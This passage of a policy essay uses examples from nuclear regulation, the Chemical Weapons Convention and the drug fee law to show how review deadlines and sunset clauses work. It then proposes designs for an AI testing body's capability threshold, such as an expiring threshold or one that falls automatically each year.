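A review date in a law helps only if somebody carries out the review and acts on it. Kosar found that US agencies had missed nearly half the deadlines Congress set. The missed deadlines covered many kinds of work besides reviews, but there is little reason to expect agencies to treat reviews as more urgent.

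For decades the NRC knew that its rules did not suit some reactor designs, but it did not fix the problem. In 2006 it was free to decide when to work on new rules, known as Part 53, and the following year it postponed the work. After the 2019 law set a deadline, the agency finished 21 months early. The deadline was probably not the only reason, since companies were by then developing more designs that did not fit the old rules, and President Trump's 2025 order called for faster licensing.

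A review can also take place on schedule and change little. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to hold a special conference every five years to review how the treaty is working, taking account of scientific developments. The members met in 2003, 2008 and 2013 without adding Novichok agents to the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. In 2018, eight months after the Salisbury attack, they could not agree on a final report. They added the agents a year later, at an ordinary annual meeting.

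The American drug fee law, which expires every five years, has a better record. Congress renewed it in 1997, 2002, 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022, and used the renewals to change the FDA's goals and what it could spend the fees on. Both the FDA and the companies would suffer if the programme ended, so the expiry date gives them a strong incentive to get it renewed.

This kind of *sunset clause*, under which a law lapses unless the legislature renews it, is risky when applied to a whole testing body. Experienced staff may leave as the date approaches, and opponents can close the body by blocking the renewal vote. The companies it tests would also gain bargaining power before each renewal, as drug companies did.

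A legislature could reduce these risks by letting only the threshold expire, while the institution and its right to examine models continue. But companies might welcome the expiry, since it would free them from their duties. The law could instead lower the threshold by a fixed proportion each year unless the agency justified a different figure. If nobody acted, the rules would then cover more companies, so the industry would want the review as much as the regulator did.
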